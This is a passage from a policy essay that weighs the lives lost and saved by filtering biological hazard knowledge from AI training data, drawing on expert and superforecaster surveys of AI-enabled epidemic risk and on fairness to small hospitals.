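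Late recognition would matter in natural outbreaks too. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, argues that defence against AI-enabled attacks depends chiefly on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses. If he is right, anything that weakens the first response does harm far beyond the cases in the table.

### What forecasters expect

The evidence on biological risk from AI remains "limited and contested", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and estimates of the risk's size come mostly from expert judgement. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to about 1% if AI both enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers produce workable plans. He estimates that this increase would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. If a filter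 led to 50 deaths, it would need to prevent only about 0.4% of those additional deaths to offset them.

Filtering would be an easy choice on those figures, but they are based on the assumption that AI has passed both thresholds and nobody has added other safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) reviewed the estimates. Their median estimates were broadly similar to his, but their typical ranges spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable attackers, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

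A larger survey allows for other safeguards. For Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

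| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering) and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. Together they remove most of the added risk, leaving 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. A filter added on top of them can prevent only some of this remaining risk. To cut the risk by 1 in 20,000, the filter would have to remove 5% of what remains. If an attack killed 100,000 people instead of a million, the filter would have to remove half.

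A newer survey makes the choice look even closer. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% (1 in 20,000) or less, and another quarter said 1% or more. If filtering leads to 50 extra deaths a year and an attack would kill a million people, even a perfect filter could at best break even under the lower estimates. Under the higher ones, the filter would have to remove at most 0.5% of the risk to break even. These forecasts also include laboratory accidents, which filtering would do little to prevent.

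After learning how little AI had helped the laboratory novices, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median risk estimate slightly, to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. The forecasters had expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure, and the virologists' predictions were the furthest off. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI raised success from 5% to 25%, the forecasters put the risk at 0.7%.

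Comparing the two surveys gives a reason to distrust conditional forecasts. The first group's median expert expected the risk to rise fivefold, to 1.5%, if AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, before Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet the median forecast in that survey was only 0.3%. However, the two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, and some respondents in the second may not have known of o3's result.

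Broader surveys produce much higher estimates. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. Spread evenly, that is more than 4% a year. The question covers far more than biology, so the figure is a poor basis for judging a biological filter.

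None of these surveys asked how much filtering itself would lower the risk, which the calculation requires. Kaelber gives a reason to expect only a small reduction. He argues that the most important AI tools for designing biological molecules are not chatbots, so stronger safeguards on frontier models probably won't prevent biological threats. His point applies best to attackers who want to alter a virus. Someone trying to copy a known one might still want a chatbot's help with the lab work. The calculation also needs the reduction in the chance of an attack from any source. If attackers can switch to an unfiltered model, a single developer's filter may prevent almost nothing while its own users still go without the hazard knowledge.

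### Who pays and who benefits

A filter can save lives overall and still be unfair, because it protects everyone whom an attack might have killed but harms patients whose doctors have no expert nearby. A patient with plague in a small hospital did not agree to this exchange and will never know that it happened. If the filter makes the rest of society safer but his care worse, society arguably owes him something.

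Supporters of filtering can reply that frontline communities would also suffer first in an attack, so they would gain more than most from preventing one. Paramedics and emergency staff would treat infectious patients before anyone knew what the disease was, and small hospitals would run out of beds and protective equipment sooner than large ones.

Suppose that all 50 lives lost to filtering each year are in communities served by small hospitals, which contain a fifth of the population. If an attack killed a million people across the country in proportion to population, 200,000 of them would be in these communities. Cutting the yearly chance of attack by 1 in 20,000 would save these communities an average of 10 lives a year, leaving a net loss of 40. They would break even only if the filter cut the chance by 1 in 4,000, or by 1 in 8,000 if their residents would die at twice the average rate.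 The reply therefore holds only for filters that reduce risk by much more than the overall test requires. It is also weaker if an attacker would choose a crowded city with large hospitals.

Paying individual victims would be impractical, because nobody could tell which patients would have lived if their doctor had used a model trained with hazard knowledge. Compensation would have to be better support for the places that lost the model's help. A developer could fund poison centres and free access to vetted references, or give licensed clinicians access to a model that retains that knowledge. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* already calls for both model safeguards and investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance and diagnostics. Whether that investment counts as compensation depends on where the money goes, since a new diagnostic system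 at a national laboratory might do little for a volunteer ambulance crew.

### Narrower filters or none

To make the case against all filtering, a critic would have to show that every available filter does more harm than good, including one that leaves response knowledge in the training data. Showing that a broad filter does harm is not enough, because the developer may have a better one available. Suppose a broad filter causes 50 deaths a year and cuts the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 20,000, which prevents 50 deaths a year on average. A narrow filter causes 5 deaths and cuts the chance by 1 in 25,000, which prevents 40. The narrow filter then saves a net 35 lives a year, while the broad one saves none. Switching from the narrow filter to the broad one would cause 45 more deaths and prevent 10 more.

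This is the most natural use of the argument about frontline defenders, and it fits Righetti's advice that the risk calls for "action, but not overreaction". He lists data filtering, classifiers and controlled access among the targeted safeguards that could reduce misuse without giving up AI's benefits, and compares them to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. To support filtering, he relies mainly on the work of O'Brien and colleagues, who did not test response knowledge.

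The objection is stronger if narrow filters do not work. Jerry Wei's account of Anthropic's experiments suggests that removing only the most dangerous text achieves little in a large model. A developer would then have to choose between a broad filter and no filter. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, refusal safeguards may already have removed most of the risk. A broad filter could then easily do more harm than good, and the objection would be a good reason not to filter.

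Anyone can remove the refusal safeguards from an open-weight model, so filtering its training data can remove more risk than it would for a model kept on a company's servers. The loss to defenders that rules out filtering the company-hosted model might therefore be worth accepting for the open-weight one, if defenders are compensated. This also depends on attackers not being able to download an equally capable unfiltered model instead.
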